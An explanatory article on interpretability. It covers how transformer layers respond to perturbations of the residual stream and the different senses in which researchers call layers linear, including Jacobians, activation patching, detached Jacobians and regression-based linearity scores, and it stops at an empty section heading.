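# How transformer layers respond to perturbations, and how far they can be treated as linear

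## The residual stream and what it means to perturb it

Nearly all large language models are transformers, a kind of neural network. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns each token a vector (a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers). The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, each of which computes an update from the vectors and adds it to them. After the last layer, the model turns the vector at the last position into a probability for every token that could come next.

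A model's activations are the numbers inside it as it runs. One simple way to study them is to change a vector at an intermediate layer, let the remaining layers run as usual, and compare the prediction with the original. If the layers were linear, doubling the change would double its effect, and one matrix per layer would describe everything that layer does to a change. Some measurements suggest that transformers come close to this, because a linear map fitted from one layer's activations to the next layer's explains most of the variance. The share it explains is called the *linearity score*. Other measurements suggest the opposite, because a change to an activation can leave the output almost the same, on a *plateau*, until a slightly larger change shifts it abruptly. To compare these results, we start with the equations of a single layer.

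### One block as two additions

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, use the name *residual stream* for the vector that the model keeps at each token position. This vector is the sum of the token's initial vector (its embedding) and the output of every layer so far. The stream is a shared channel that does no processing of its own. Whatever one layer adds stays there unless a later layer adds something that cancels it.

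Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, write one layer, or *block*, of the now usual design like this:

$$a_l = \mathrm{Attention}_l(\mathrm{Norm}(h_l)), \qquad \hat h_l = h_l + a_l$$

$$m_l = \mathrm{MLP}_l(\mathrm{Norm}(\hat h_l)), \qquad h_{l+1} = \hat h_l + m_l$$

Here $h_l$ is the residual stream at the input of block $l$, one vector of dimension $d$ for each position. The first line adds the output of the attention sublayer, and the second adds the output of the MLP (multilayer perceptron). The path that copies $h_l$ unchanged into $h_{l+1}$ is the *skip connection*. The block's *update* is what it adds to the stream, $a_l + m_l = h_{l+1} - h_l$. This design is called pre-normalization because Norm acts on the input of each sublayer and never on the running sum. The original 2017 transformer normalized after each addition, so its blocks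 had no path that copied the input unchanged to the output.

After the last block, the model normalizes the residual stream once more and multiplies it by an output matrix. This gives a score, or *logit*, for each token in the vocabulary. A softmax then turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating them and rescaling the results to sum to one.

Attention moves information between positions. A block runs many attention heads in parallel and sums their outputs. Each head multiplies every position's vector by a matrix to get a value vector. For each position, it then takes a weighted average of the value vectors at that position and earlier ones, and multiplies the average by an output matrix. The weights come from a softmax over the dot products between the receiving position's query vector and each source position's key vector. The MLP treats each position separately. It maps the vector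 into a wider space, typically of dimension $4d$, applies a nonlinear function to each entry (ReLU, for example, sets negative entries to zero), and maps the result back to dimension $d$.

Normalization comes in two common versions. LayerNorm subtracts from each vector the mean of its entries, divides by their standard deviation, and then applies a learned scale and shift to each coordinate. RMSNorm, which the Llama models use, skips the subtraction and divides by the root mean square. *Geometric Interpretation of Layer Normalization and a Comparative Analysis with RMSNorm* (Gupta, Ozdemir and Anumanchipalli, 2024) describes LayerNorm geometrically. LayerNorm removes the vector's component along the direction $(1, 1, \ldots, 1)$, rescales what is left to length 1, and multiplies by $\sqrt d$. Before the learned scale and shift, every normalized vector therefore has the same length, which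 is 64 in a model with $d = 4096$. The length of the residual stream itself can vary. Gupta and colleagues passed a million tokens of Wikipedia through seven models and found that the stream's length grew with depth, steeply in GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B.

In Llama 3.1 70B, Csordás and colleagues measured the length of each block's update relative to the residual stream it is added to. The ratio held steady through the first half of the network, dropped sharply around the middle and rose again only in the last few blocks.

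### The Jacobian and its stretch factors

Let $f$ be a block, or any run of consecutive blocks, regarded as a function of the vector at one position with everything else held fixed. Its *Jacobian* $J$ at an input $x$ is the $d \times d$ matrix of first derivatives: the entry in row $i$, column $j$ is the rate at which output coordinate $i$ changes as input coordinate $j$ does. For a perturbation $\delta$,

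$$f(x + \delta) = f(x) + J\delta + r(\delta).$$

The first two terms are the first-order prediction, and $r$ is the remainder. When $f$ is smooth, $r$ shrinks roughly with the square of $\delta$, so the prediction is always good for a small enough perturbation. How small it must be has to be measured. For a block with a skip connection, $J = I + R$, where $I$ is the identity matrix and $R$ is the Jacobian of the update. If the update did not depend on the input, $R$ would be zero and a perturbation would pass through the block unchanged.

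A toy block with $d = 2$ and a single hidden unit shows the pieces at work. The unit computes $t = x_1 + 2x_2$, and the block adds $0.15\,t^2$ times the vector $(2, -1)$ to the stream:

$$f(x) = x + 0.15\,(x_1 + 2x_2)^2 \begin{pmatrix} 2 \\ -1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

At $x = (1, 0)$ the output is $(1.3, -0.15)$ and the Jacobian is

$$J = \begin{pmatrix} 1.6 & 1.2 \\ -0.3 & 0.4 \end{pmatrix}.$$

| Perturbation $\delta$ | Its length | First-order prediction | Actual output | Remainder |
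|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.08, 0.06) | 0.1 | (1.5, −0.15) | (1.512, −0.156) | (0.012, −0.006) |
| (0.8, 0.6) | 1 | (3.3, −0.15) | (4.5, −0.75) | (1.2, −0.6) |
| (−0.06, 0.08) | 0.1 | (1.3, −0.1) | (1.303, −0.1015) | (0.003, −0.0015) |

The perturbation in the second row is ten times as long as the one in the first, and its remainder is a hundred times as large. The remainder is about 7% of the predicted change at length 0.1 and about 67% at length 1.

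The perturbations in the first and third rows both have length 0.1, and $J$ maps them to changes of length 0.2 and 0.05. The factors 2 and 0.5 are the *singular values* of $J$. A matrix maps a circle of perturbations to an ellipse, and its singular values are the factors by which it stretches or shrinks the circle along the ellipse's axes. In $d$ dimensions there are $d$ singular values, and the largest is the greatest factor by which any small perturbation can grow. Eigenvalues describe only the vectors that a matrix maps to multiples of themselves, so they can fail to show this growth at all. For example, both eigenvalues of the toy $J$ equal 1, although its largest singular value is 2.

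Fernando and Guitchounts (2026), in *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream*, computed the exact Jacobian of every block in three models, including Llama 3.1 8B, where each Jacobian is a 4096 × 4096 matrix. They passed each vector through an isolated copy of the block as if it were the only token in the text. With one token the attention weight is always 1, so these Jacobians leave out changes in the attention weights and any effect of one position on another. Multiplying the Jacobians of successive blocks shows how a small perturbation changes as it passes through them.

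### Running the experiment

A perturbation experiment replaces the derivative with an actual change. The usual procedure has four steps:

1. Run the model on a prompt and store the output, along with the residual stream at one chosen layer and one chosen token position.
2. Construct an altered version of the stored vector.
3. Run the same prompt again, overwrite the vector at that layer and position with the altered one, and let the remaining blocks compute from there.
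4. Compare the two runs, then repeat with larger or smaller alterations.

In *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, Heimersheim and Mendel (2024) ran GPT-2 small on ten-token sequences. They changed the vector at the last position at the input of the second block, then compared the runs with and without the change, either in the final layer or at the output. Attention in these models draws only on the current and earlier positions, so a change at the last position doesn't affect other positions, which keeps the experiment simple.

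Overwriting an activation in this way is called *activation patching*. In its best-known form, the replacement comes from a second prompt. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) use the prompts "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". They insert some of the activations from the Louvre run into the Colosseum run and check how far the output moves from "Rome" towards "Paris". Because the prompts differ only in the landmark, a large shift locates the part of the model that handles the landmark, rather than the parts that handle English or statements about places in general.

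Patching activations from a run that shows the behaviour into one that lacks it tests whether those activations are sufficient to restore it, while patching in the other direction tests whether they are necessary. Neither result implies the other. A weak effect is ambiguous because later components sometimes compensate for a disrupted one. Heimersheim and Nanda cite one study in which this backup restored about 70% of the lost contribution.

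### Adding, rotating and interpolating

The simplest perturbation adds a vector, giving $h + \alpha v$, with $\alpha$ increasing from zero. The effect depends heavily on $v$. In GPT-2 small, Heimersheim and Mendel found that uniformly random directions had much less effect than random directions matched to the mean and covariance of real activations. Comparing a meaningful direction with uniform noise can therefore make the direction look special when it merely resembles ordinary activations.

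A rotation changes the vector's direction but keeps its length, or norm. Heimersheim and Mendel rotated each activation from 0° to 180°, where it points in the opposite direction, and used the angle to measure the size of the perturbation.

Interpolation moves between two activations that the model itself produces, though the points between them may not occur in normal use. In *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) took pairs of prompts such as "The house at the end of the street was very" and "The house at the end of the street was in". They stored the last position's vectors $A$ and $B$ after the first layer and ran the model on 50 evenly spaced points $A + \alpha(B - A)$.

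The norm of the residual stream matters because every sublayer starts by normalizing its input. Under RMSNorm, doubling the length of a vector doesn't change what the next attention or MLP sublayer receives, so a perturbation along the activation's own direction has no effect on that sublayer's output. The effect of a perturbation at right angles to the activation depends on how far it turns the activation. A perpendicular vector of length 5 turns an activation of length 50 by nearly 6°, but turns one of length 500 by only about 0.6°. Because the residual stream's norm grows with depth, the same added vector is a large perturbation early in the network and a small one late, so comparisons across layers need either an angle or a size relative to the activation.

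Straight-line interpolation has a related problem, because the path between two vectors of equal length cuts inside the sphere. The midpoint's length is the original length times the cosine of half the angle between the vectors, which gives 97% for vectors 30° apart and 71% for perpendicular ones. Janiak and colleagues argue that most interpolations stay close to the sphere because the space has so many dimensions. But random vectors in many dimensions are nearly perpendicular, so this holds only if real activations lie at modest angles to one another. Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation Plateaus: Where and How They Emerge*, avoid the problem by interpolating the direction along the sphere and the length separately, which keeps the intermediate vectors from becoming unusually short.

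### Reading off the effect

The most direct readout is the Euclidean distance between the disturbed and undisturbed activations at a late layer. It registers every change, including changes that never reach the prediction because the final normalization discards overall length and the output matrix weights some directions far more than others. Researchers often rescale the distance. Janiak and colleagues divide it by the distance between the two endpoints' outputs, so every curve ends at 1 however much the two prompts' predictions differ. Shinkle and Heimersheim divide the distance from the first endpoint's output by the sum of the distances from both endpoints' outputs, and note that two widely separated points can share the same value. For example, a point far from both endpoints scores about 0.5, the same as the midpoint between them.

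Cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between the two activations, ignores their lengths. It is also insensitive to small changes in direction, since a 6° turn lowers it only from 1 to about 0.995. Any large component common to all activations also keeps it high.

KL divergence measures how far the perturbed next-token distribution is from the original. It covers the whole vocabulary, so it is a natural summary of the model's output at one position, but it does not show which tokens became more or less likely. It is also flat near zero. Suppose the model gives two tokens equal probability and a perturbation raises the logit of one. A shift of 0.1 gives a KL divergence of about 0.00125, and a shift of 1 gives about 0.12, nearly a hundred times as much. Even a perfectly linear response in the logits would therefore produce a KL curve that starts flat and then climbs, so a flat stretch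 in KL is weak evidence of a plateau unless a distance or a logit is flat there too.

For questions with a known answer, Heimersheim and Nanda put the most trust in the logit difference, the correct token's logit minus that of a chosen wrong one, because it responds roughly linearly to what each component adds to the stream. However, a patch that only damages the model can lower the wrong answer's logit and so look like an improvement. Probabilities distort more, because the same gain of 2 in a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on where it started. The rank of the correct token moves only in jumps, so it can make a gradual change look like a threshold. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, found that changing only the metric or the corruption method can lead to different conclusions about the same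 model.

The measured effect of a perturbation can depend on which token positions are measured. Csordás and colleagues skipped one block of Llama 3.1 70B at a time, which removes that block's update from the stream, on a handful of grade-school mathematics problems. When they measured all positions, skipping a block in the second half of the network affected the predictions about as much as skipping an earlier one. When they skipped a block only up to some position and measured only the positions after it, blocks in the second half had barely any effect on later computation, apart from a few at the very top.

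## Four senses in which a layer can be called linear

Papers on transformers use "linear" for at least four properties of a layer, and a layer can have one of them without the others. In the definitions below, $f$ is a layer or several consecutive layers, and $J(x)$ is its Jacobian at the input $x$.

*Regression linearity* is a property of a layer on a whole dataset. Run the layer on many inputs $x_1, \ldots, x_n$, find the one matrix $W$ and offset $b$ that minimize the total squared error, and compute

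$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i \|f(x_i) - Wx_i - b\|^2}{\sum_i \|f(x_i) - \bar f\|^2},$$

where $\bar f$ is the average output. A score of 1 means that a single matrix and offset reproduce every output. A score of 0 means that they do no better than guessing the average output every time. The linearity score is a measure of this kind.

*Local linearity* is a property of a layer around one input. It holds at $x$ out to a radius $r$ if, for every perturbation $\delta$ no longer than $r$,

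$$\|f(x+\delta) - f(x) - J(x)\delta\| \le \tau\,\|\delta\|,$$

where $\tau$ is a tolerance such as 0.1. Since every differentiable function passes for a small enough radius, the claim means little without a stated radius and tolerance.

*Constancy* holds on a region if the Jacobians at all its points are close to one fixed matrix $M$, meaning that the largest singular value of $J(x) - M$ is at most a small number $\varepsilon$ for every $x$ in the region. If the region is convex, constancy is stronger than the two properties above, because $M$ then predicts the effect of any step $\delta$ inside the region with an error of at most $\varepsilon\|\delta\|$, and using $M$ as the regression matrix leaves at most $\varepsilon^2$ times the variance of the inputs unexplained.

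Some methods implicitly depend on constancy. The Jacobian lens, which Anthropic researchers describe in the Transformer Circuits Thread, uses the average linearized effect of an activation on the model's likelihood of producing a given token. This average represents individual cases well only if they are similar.

A layer $f$ has *input-specific linearity* at an input $x^*$ if some matrix $A(x^*)$ satisfies $f(x^*) = A(x^*)\,x^*$ exactly. In a transformer, freezing the attention weights, normalization scales and activation gates at their values for $x^*$ gives one such matrix, because only matrix multiplications and additions remain.

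### Functions that have one property and lack another

One-dimensional functions are enough to show that the four properties are distinct, and in one dimension the Jacobian is the slope. Let $x$ be uniform on $[-1, 1]$ and let $f(x) = x + 0.1\sin(50x)$. The graph is a diagonal line with a fine ripple on it. The ripple has a variance of about 0.005, against 0.333 for $x$ itself, so the best straight line has a score of 0.985.

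The slope of this function is $1 + 5\cos(50x)$, which oscillates between −4 and 6 with a period of 0.126. On about 44% of the interval, a slight increase in $x$ lowers the output. At $x = 0$ the slope is 6, so the Jacobian predicts that a step of 0.06 raises the output by 0.36. The actual rise is 0.074, and the regression line, which omits the ripple, predicts 0.060.

The regression error depends on the ripple's height, but the slopes depend on its height times its frequency. A ripple with a tenth of the height and ten times the frequency would have the same slopes and a score above 0.999. A high score therefore doesn't limit how much the Jacobian can vary, unless something else rules out high-frequency ripples.

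The function $f(x) = x^2$ fails in the opposite way. On $[-1, 1]$ it falls as much on the left as it rises on the right, so the best-fitting line is flat, at height 1/3, and explains none of the variance. But the function is smooth, and the first-order prediction for a step $\delta$ is off by exactly $\delta^2$. With a tolerance of 0.1, the prediction therefore holds for steps of up to 0.1 from any point. For the rippled line, it is guaranteed to hold only for steps of up to 0.0008 at the same tolerance.

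The score of $x^2$ also depends on the distribution of $x$. If $x$ is uniform on $[0, 1]$ instead, the best line explains 94% of the variance. Regression linearity is therefore a property of a function and a dataset together, so a transformer layer's score can change with the input text.

| Function on [−1, 1] | Regression score | Slope | Exact form at input $x$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x + 0.1\sin(50x)$ | 0.985 | from −4 to 6 | $(1 + 0.1\sin(50x)/x)\cdot x$ |
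| $x^2$ | 0 | from −2 to 2 | $x \cdot x$ |
| $\lvert x\rvert$ | 0 | −1 or 1 | $\mathrm{sign}(x)\cdot x$ |
| $3x + 1$ | 1 | 3 everywhere | $(3 + 1/x)\cdot x$, undefined at 0 |

Comparing Jacobians only at data points can mislead as well. Suppose the dataset consists of the 15 points in $[-1, 1]$ that are multiples of $2\pi/50$. The rippled line has slope 6 at each of them, so the Jacobians are identical. The outputs there lie exactly on the line $y = x$, so the regression also fits perfectly, but with slope 1. Both measurements would make the function look linear, but with different slopes, because neither covers the stretches between the data points.

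### Linear and affine

A function is linear in the strict sense if it preserves weighted sums, $f(ax + by) = af(x) + bf(y)$, which implies that it maps zero to zero. An *affine* function adds a fixed offset to a linear one, $f(x) = Wx + b$. Papers on neural networks often call both linear. The distinction doesn't matter for perturbations, because the offset cancels and $f(x+\delta) - f(x) = W\delta$.

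In regression, the offset affects the score. The formula above measures errors against the variance of the outputs. Measuring them against the outputs' squared size instead gives the flat line fitted to $x^2$ a score of 56% rather than 0, even though that line does not depend on $x$.

For input-specific linearity, a matrix $A(x)$ with $f(x) = A(x)\,x$ can exist at $x = 0$ only if $f(0) = 0$, so $3x + 1$ has no exact form there. Apart from this condition, exact forms are easy to find, and control engineers have used them for decades to apply linear methods to nonlinear systems. A continuously differentiable function that maps zero to zero always has an exact form, and in general it has more than one (Kamaldar, 2026, *Nonlinear Moving-Horizon Estimation Using State- and Control-Dependent Models*). In two or more dimensions, adding to $A(x)$ any matrix that maps $x$ to zero gives another valid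 choice.

One choice needs hardly any information about $f$:

$$A(x) = \frac{f(x)\,x^\top}{\|x\|^2}.$$

Multiplying the matrix $f(x)x^\top/\|x\|^2$ by $x$ returns $f(x)$, because $x^\top x = \|x\|^2$. Kamaldar applies this construction to a control input that is never zero. It works for any function at any nonzero input, even for a table of random numbers. We therefore learn nothing about a layer from the fact that its output equals some matrix times its input. What matters is which matrix the researcher used and how they arrived at it.

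Multiplying the input $x^*$ by the ordinary Jacobian $J(x^*)$ usually does not reproduce the output $f(x^*)$ exactly. The first-order approximation around $x^*$ is $J(x^*)\,x$ plus the offset $f(x^*) - J(x^*)\,x^*$, which is zero only in special cases. The best-known case is a network whose only nonlinear function is ReLU and whose layers have no bias terms. Doubling the input of such a network doubles its output. As the biology company Arcadia Science explains in a review of these methods, the Jacobian of a ReLU network at a given input reproduces the output exactly, and the network is piecewise linear. The same matrix applies to every input in a region where no ReLU switches on or off.

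### How Golden builds the detached Jacobian

A transformer isn't piecewise linear, because its attention weights, normalization scales and smooth gates change continuously with the input. But in *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models*, Golden (2025) constructs a matrix for each input that exactly reproduces the model's output at that input. This extends two earlier results. Mohan and colleagues (2019) used the piecewise linearity of ReLU networks to analyse image denoisers, and Elhage and colleagues froze the attention pattern in small transformers without MLPs.

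Golden's method freezes part of each nonlinear operation at its value for the input $x^*$ and leaves a factor of $x$ free:

- In normalization, Golden fixes the scale that divides the vector, so that the operation becomes multiplication by a constant.
- The Swish activation is $x$ times a sigmoid, a smooth gate between 0 and 1. Golden fixes the gate. The MLPs in Llama 3 multiply two branches, $\mathrm{Swish}(Wx)$ and $Zx$, entry by entry, and there the method fixes the whole Swish branch and keeps $Zx$.
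- In attention, the value vectors are already linear in $x$, so Golden fixes only the softmax weights.

The skip connections and weight matrices need no change. What remains is a truly linear function of the input embeddings, and at $x^*$ it gives the same output as the model. Its Jacobian is the *detached Jacobian*, written $J^+$:

$$y^* = \sum_{i=0}^{k} J_i^+(x^*)\,x_i^*.$$

Here $x_i^*$ is the embedding of input token $i$, and $y^*$ is the final vector, which the model decodes into the next token. Each input token has its own matrix, which is 3072 × 3072 in Llama 3.2 3B and depends on the entire sequence. The name comes from the "detach" operation in the neural network library PyTorch. This operation leaves a value unchanged when the model runs but treats it as a constant when the library computes derivatives, so the model's predictions stay the same. The method needs no training, but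 it requires layers without offsets. Many open models meet this requirement.

Golden ran the method on models from the Llama 3, Qwen 3 and Gemma 3 families, up to Qwen 3 14B, and on versions of Phi 4, Ministral, OLMo 2 and a distilled DeepSeek model. The relative reconstruction error was below $10^{-13}$ in 64-bit arithmetic. An earlier version of the paper, *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings* (Golden, 2025), included a compressed Llama 3.3 70B and reported errors of about $10^{-6}$ in 32-bit arithmetic and $10^{-3}$ in 16-bit arithmetic.

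The error shrinks as the arithmetic becomes more precise, as expected if rounding were its only source. The reconstruction is an algebraic identity that would also hold for a transformer with random weights. It confirms that the code is correct, but it is not evidence that training makes a transformer nearly linear.

Golden also multiplied the ordinary Jacobian by the input, and the result was far from the output. This comparison doesn't test local linearity, because it leaves out the offset. The function $3x + 1$ would fail it, even though its slope predicts every change exactly. Normalization alone can produce a large discrepancy. Since a vector's length has no effect on the output of RMSNorm, the ordinary Jacobian maps the vector itself to zero, while the detached Jacobian maps it to the full normalized output.

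### The low rank of the matrices

The identity holds whatever the weights are, but the singular values of the matrices can still be informative. Golden measured each matrix's *stable rank*, the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest squared singular value. It equals 1 for a matrix that sends every input along a single output direction, and $d$ for one that stretches all $d$ directions equally. Over 100 short phrases, the matrix for the first input token had an average stable rank of 1.06 in Llama 3.2 3B and 1.01 in Qwen 3 4B. At 1.06, the largest squared singular value is about 94% of the sum.

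The stable rank of the matrix from the embeddings up to a given layer fell steadily with depth. For single layers, treated as separate matrices, stable rank had a large peak near the end of the network.

Golden translated the singular vectors into words by looking for tokens with similar vectors. For the prompt "The bridge out of Marin is the", Llama 3.2 3B predicts "most". Its leading output directions translated to "most" and "first", and its leading input directions translated to words in the prompt, such as "bridge" and "Marin". Qwen 3 14B predicted "only". Its words became intelligible at about layer 25, where many were terms for bridges and roads, and "only" became prominent in later layers. In 38 of the 100 phrases, Qwen's lesser directions included related words in other languages, mostly Chinese.

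Part of this follows from the construction. A matrix with a stable rank near 1 sends almost any input along its leading output direction. Since the outputs of these matrices add up to the model's prediction, their leading directions should correspond to likely next tokens. The words found at intermediate layers and in the lesser directions are more informative.

The low rank is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the exact matrix is not unique. The matrix $f(x)x^\top/\|x\|^2$ has a stable rank of exactly 1 for every function, including functions that depend on all $d$ input directions. Golden's matrices come from the model's own operations, so their rank describes how those operations combine once frozen. The model's response to a change in its input depends instead on the ordinary Jacobian, which can have a different rank.

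### What happens when the input changes

Suppose $f(x) = A(x)\,x$ and the input moves from $x^*$ to $x^* + \delta$. The output then changes by

$$f(x^* + \delta) - f(x^*) = A(x^*)\,\delta + \big[A(x^* + \delta) - A(x^*)\big](x^* + \delta).$$

The detached Jacobian supplies only the first term. The second term comes from the frozen parts, which in fact change with the input, and it multiplies their change by the whole activation instead of by the small perturbation. Even a slight change in a gate or an attention weight can therefore matter as much as the first term. Shrinking $\delta$ doesn't make the second term relatively smaller, since both terms shrink in proportion to $\delta$.

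Freezing the squared function at $x^* = 0.5$ gives $0.5x$, which has slope 0.5, while the true slope there is 1. The frozen form misses half of the change, however small the step. The next table makes the same comparison for the three operations that Golden freezes.

| Operation and change in input | Output before | Frozen prediction | Ordinary Jacobian's prediction | Actual output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
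| $x^2$, from 0.5 to 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.36 |
| Swish, from −2 to −1.9 | −0.238 | −0.226 | −0.247 | −0.247 |
| Scaling a vector to length 1, from (3, 4) to (3.3, 4.4) | (0.6, 0.8) | (0.66, 0.88) | (0.6, 0.8) | (0.6, 0.8) |
| Attention over two values, 1 and 0, with equal scores; the first score rises by 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.525 | 0.525 |

For Swish, the frozen gate predicts a rise in the output, but the output falls. In the attention example, the perturbation changes only how strongly the receiving position attends to each source, so it has no effect when the attention weights are frozen.

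Golden states that the matrices are accurate only at the input used to compute them, and that the matrices a short distance away will be extremely different. The paper calls the model "pointwise" linear. Its first version called this property "locally linear" in the title and throughout, although it gave the same warning about nearby inputs. Readers who know only the earlier title could easily mistake it for a claim about perturbations.

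Golden considers the limit less important for language models, because their inputs are tokens and only certain points in the embedding space occur. This is a fair argument for describing one prediction, but it doesn't help with perturbations in the middle of the network, where the residual stream can take any value, or with the effect of replacing one word with another. In Golden's example of three prompts that start with the same token, the matrix for that token differs each time because the later tokens differ.

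As further support, Golden describes a steering experiment that computes the detached Jacobian at an intermediate layer for the phrase "The Golden Gate", multiplies it by the embeddings of an unrelated prompt, and mixes the result into that prompt's activations. Given "Here is a painting of the", Qwen 3 8B then continued with the Golden Gate Bridge in San Francisco. Gemma 3 12B, prompted about a trip to New York, described a fictional Broadway show called "The Golden Gate Bridge Bridge".

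These pilot results, with one example shown for each of three models, suggest that the matrix carries the concept from the phrase that produced it. But steering works here because the old matrix mispredicts the model's response to the new prompt. A matrix that correctly predicted the response to "Here is a painting of the" would not have changed the continuation.

Control engineers handle the same limit by recomputing the matrix as the system moves. *Prevalence and scalable control of localized networks* (2022) separates *Jacobian linearization*, which approximates changes around a fixed point, from *extended linearization*, which is exact but uses a matrix that depends on the current state. Kamaldar's estimator infers a system's state from noisy measurements. It freezes the matrices along an estimated trajectory, solves the resulting linear problem, and repeats this along the improved trajectory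 until the estimate settles. In a quadrotor benchmark, its altitude error was 58 times smaller than that of a standard Jacobian-based filter. Exact matrices can thus be very useful for prediction if they are recomputed.

Freezing can also be the better choice for measuring how much each part of a model contributed to one output. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) discusses this for LayerNorm. Removing one component's output from the residual stream shrinks the normalization scale, so LayerNorm amplifies the remaining components, which hides part of the removal's effect. The ordinary gradient includes this compensation and so underestimates the component's contribution. With the scale frozen, the gradient measures the component's direct contribution before the rescaling.

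## The finding that consecutive layers are nearly linear

The best-known claim that transformers are close to linear concerns regression linearity. In *Your Transformer is Secretly Linear*, Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2024) recorded the residual stream at successive layers of open language models and fitted one matrix to each pair of neighbouring layers. The models were decoders, which attend only to the current and earlier tokens and predict the next one, and came from families including GPT, LLaMA, OPT and BLOOM. All of them had linearity scores close to 1, and the paper's headline figure is 0.99. The models were already ageing by 2024. GPT-2 dates from 2019, OPT and BLOOM from 2022, and Llama 2 from 2023.

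### How the score works

Let the rows of a matrix $X$ hold the activations of $n$ tokens at one layer, and let the rows of $Y$ hold the activations of the same tokens at the next layer. Subtract each column's average, so that both matrices are centred. Then divide each matrix by its Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of its squared entries, to get $\tilde X$ and $\tilde Y$. The linearity score is

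$$1 - \min_{A \in \mathbb{R}^{d\times d}} \|\tilde X A - \tilde Y\|_F^2 .$$

Choosing $A = 0$ gives an error of exactly 1, so the minimum error is at most 1 and the score always lies between 0 and 1. Rescaling $X$ does not affect the score, because $A$ can undo it, and rescaling $Y$ expresses the error as a fraction of the total variance. The score therefore equals the $R^2$ of an ordinary linear regression, where centring the data replaces the intercept.

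The abstract calls the linearity score a Procrustes similarity, but Procrustes similarity minimizes the error over orthogonal matrices only, which rotate or reflect a cloud of points without changing its shape. Suppose the activations have two uncorrelated coordinates with equal variance, and a layer doubles one of them. The linearity score is 1, because a matrix can double a coordinate, but the score with orthogonal matrices is about 0.90. If the layer erases one coordinate instead, the linearity score is still 1, and the orthogonal version drops to 0.41. A layer can therefore have a linearity score of 0.99 even if it stretches some directions and deletes others.

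The linear fit leaves 1% of the variance unexplained. Because variance is a squared quantity, the typical error is about a tenth as long as the typical distance between an activation and the average activation. Whether that error is small depends on how much a block changes the stream, and Razzhigaev and colleagues found that blocks add little compared with what the stream already contains. When they fitted only the update, without the skip connection, the score fell significantly.

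The score also sums errors over all directions, so high-variance directions dominate it, whether or not the model relies on them. Salfati (2026), in *Variance Is Not Importance*, found that the top two of GPT-2's 768 directions, ranked by variance, hold 90% of the variance after block 3. Projecting the activations in blocks 3 to 8 onto the 256 highest-variance directions kept about 99.9% of the variance but raised perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, from 47 to 145. An approximation can therefore miss a thousandth of the variance at each block and still make the model's predictions much worse, at least when the errors pass through several blocks.

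### Text and image tokens

Mussabayev and Mussabayev (2026), in *MLLM-Microscope*, applied the same score to multimodal models, in which an image encoder turns a picture into vectors that enter the language model as extra tokens. They compared LLaVA-NeXT, which connects the encoder to the language model with a small adapter, and OmniFusion, which uses a more complex adapter built from transformer layers. Both use Mistral 7B, an older language model. On 16 random examples from ScienceQA, a set of school science questions, text tokens had almost perfect scores in both models. The scores for image tokens declined slightly with depth in LLaVA-NeXT and stayed steadier in OmniFusion. Mussabayev and Mussabayev suggest, but did not test, that OmniFusion's adapter does more of the processing in advance and leaves less for the later layers.

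The text result has a more basic problem, which is that the 16 examples contained only 1,563 text tokens, fewer than the 4,096 coordinates in each activation. With so few tokens, a matrix can fit almost any set of outputs exactly, including random numbers, as long as the input vectors are linearly independent. If the fit was unconstrained, as in the formula, a score near 1 is guaranteed whatever the layers do. The 21,964 image tokens are enough to make the score informative, but a matrix fitted to outputs unrelated to the inputs would still score about 4,096/21,963, or 0.19. The effective number of image tokens is also smaller, because patches of the same picture resemble one another.

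Mussabayev and Mussabayev also report a version of the score that is meant to leave out the skip connection. As they write it, the matrix has to predict $\tilde Y - \tilde X$ from $\tilde X$:

$$1 - \min_A \|\tilde X A - (\tilde Y - \tilde X)\|_F^2 = 1 - \min_A \|\tilde X (A + I) - \tilde Y\|_F^2 .$$

Since $A$ can be any matrix, so can $A + I$, and the two scores are identical. The formula would have to divide the error by the variance of the difference to measure the update on its own. It therefore doesn't support the conclusion that the updates in these models are also highly linear, although the code may compute something else.

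Razzhigaev and colleagues do not report how many tokens or which texts they used to get the 0.99 score, so readers cannot check how much of it comes from fitting and scoring on the same tokens. Measuring the error on new text would show this. Yom Din, Karidi and colleagues (2023) did so in *Jump to Conclusions* for their own fits between layers, fitting on 9,000 Wikipedia sentences and scoring on 3,000 others.

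### Which tokens the matrix misses

The score is an average, so it can be high even when a few errors are very large. If the matrix is perfect for 99 tokens in 100 and useless for the hundredth, with an error there as large as the variance of the activations, the score is still 0.99. Razzhigaev and colleagues conjecture that something like this happens in real models. Under their "feature triggering" hypothesis, rare features on a few tokens trigger strongly nonlinear processing that has a large influence on the model's behaviour.

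Their evidence is the distribution of errors in OPT-1.3B. In some layers it has a long tail, so the matrix fits most tokens well and a few very badly. This supports half of the hypothesis, but it does not show that the badly fitted tokens matter more to the output than the others, or that particular features cause the errors. One way to test whether those tokens matter more would be to replace a layer with its fitted matrix, restore the true activations only at the worst-fitted tokens, and measure how much of the lost performance comes back.

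In *LLM-Microscope*, the same group (Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk et al., 2025) defined a token's nonlinearity as the length of the error that the fitted matrix makes on it, averaged over layers. They also trained a second model to reconstruct the preceding text from one token's activations, to measure how much context the token carries. Determiners and punctuation carried the most context, and nouns were among the tokens that carried the least. Tokens that carried more context also tended to have smaller errors.

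The relationship held in all 13 models but varied in strength, with a correlation of 0.561 in Gemma 2 9B, 0.482 in OPT 6.7B and 0.050 in Llama 3 8B. One quantity therefore accounts for about 31% of the variation in the other in Gemma, but 0.25% in Llama. The error is also an absolute length, so a token with an unusually long activation can look nonlinear for that reason alone. Still, the study suggests that nonlinear processing tends to be less common on the function words and commas that models use to store context.

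### What training does to linearity

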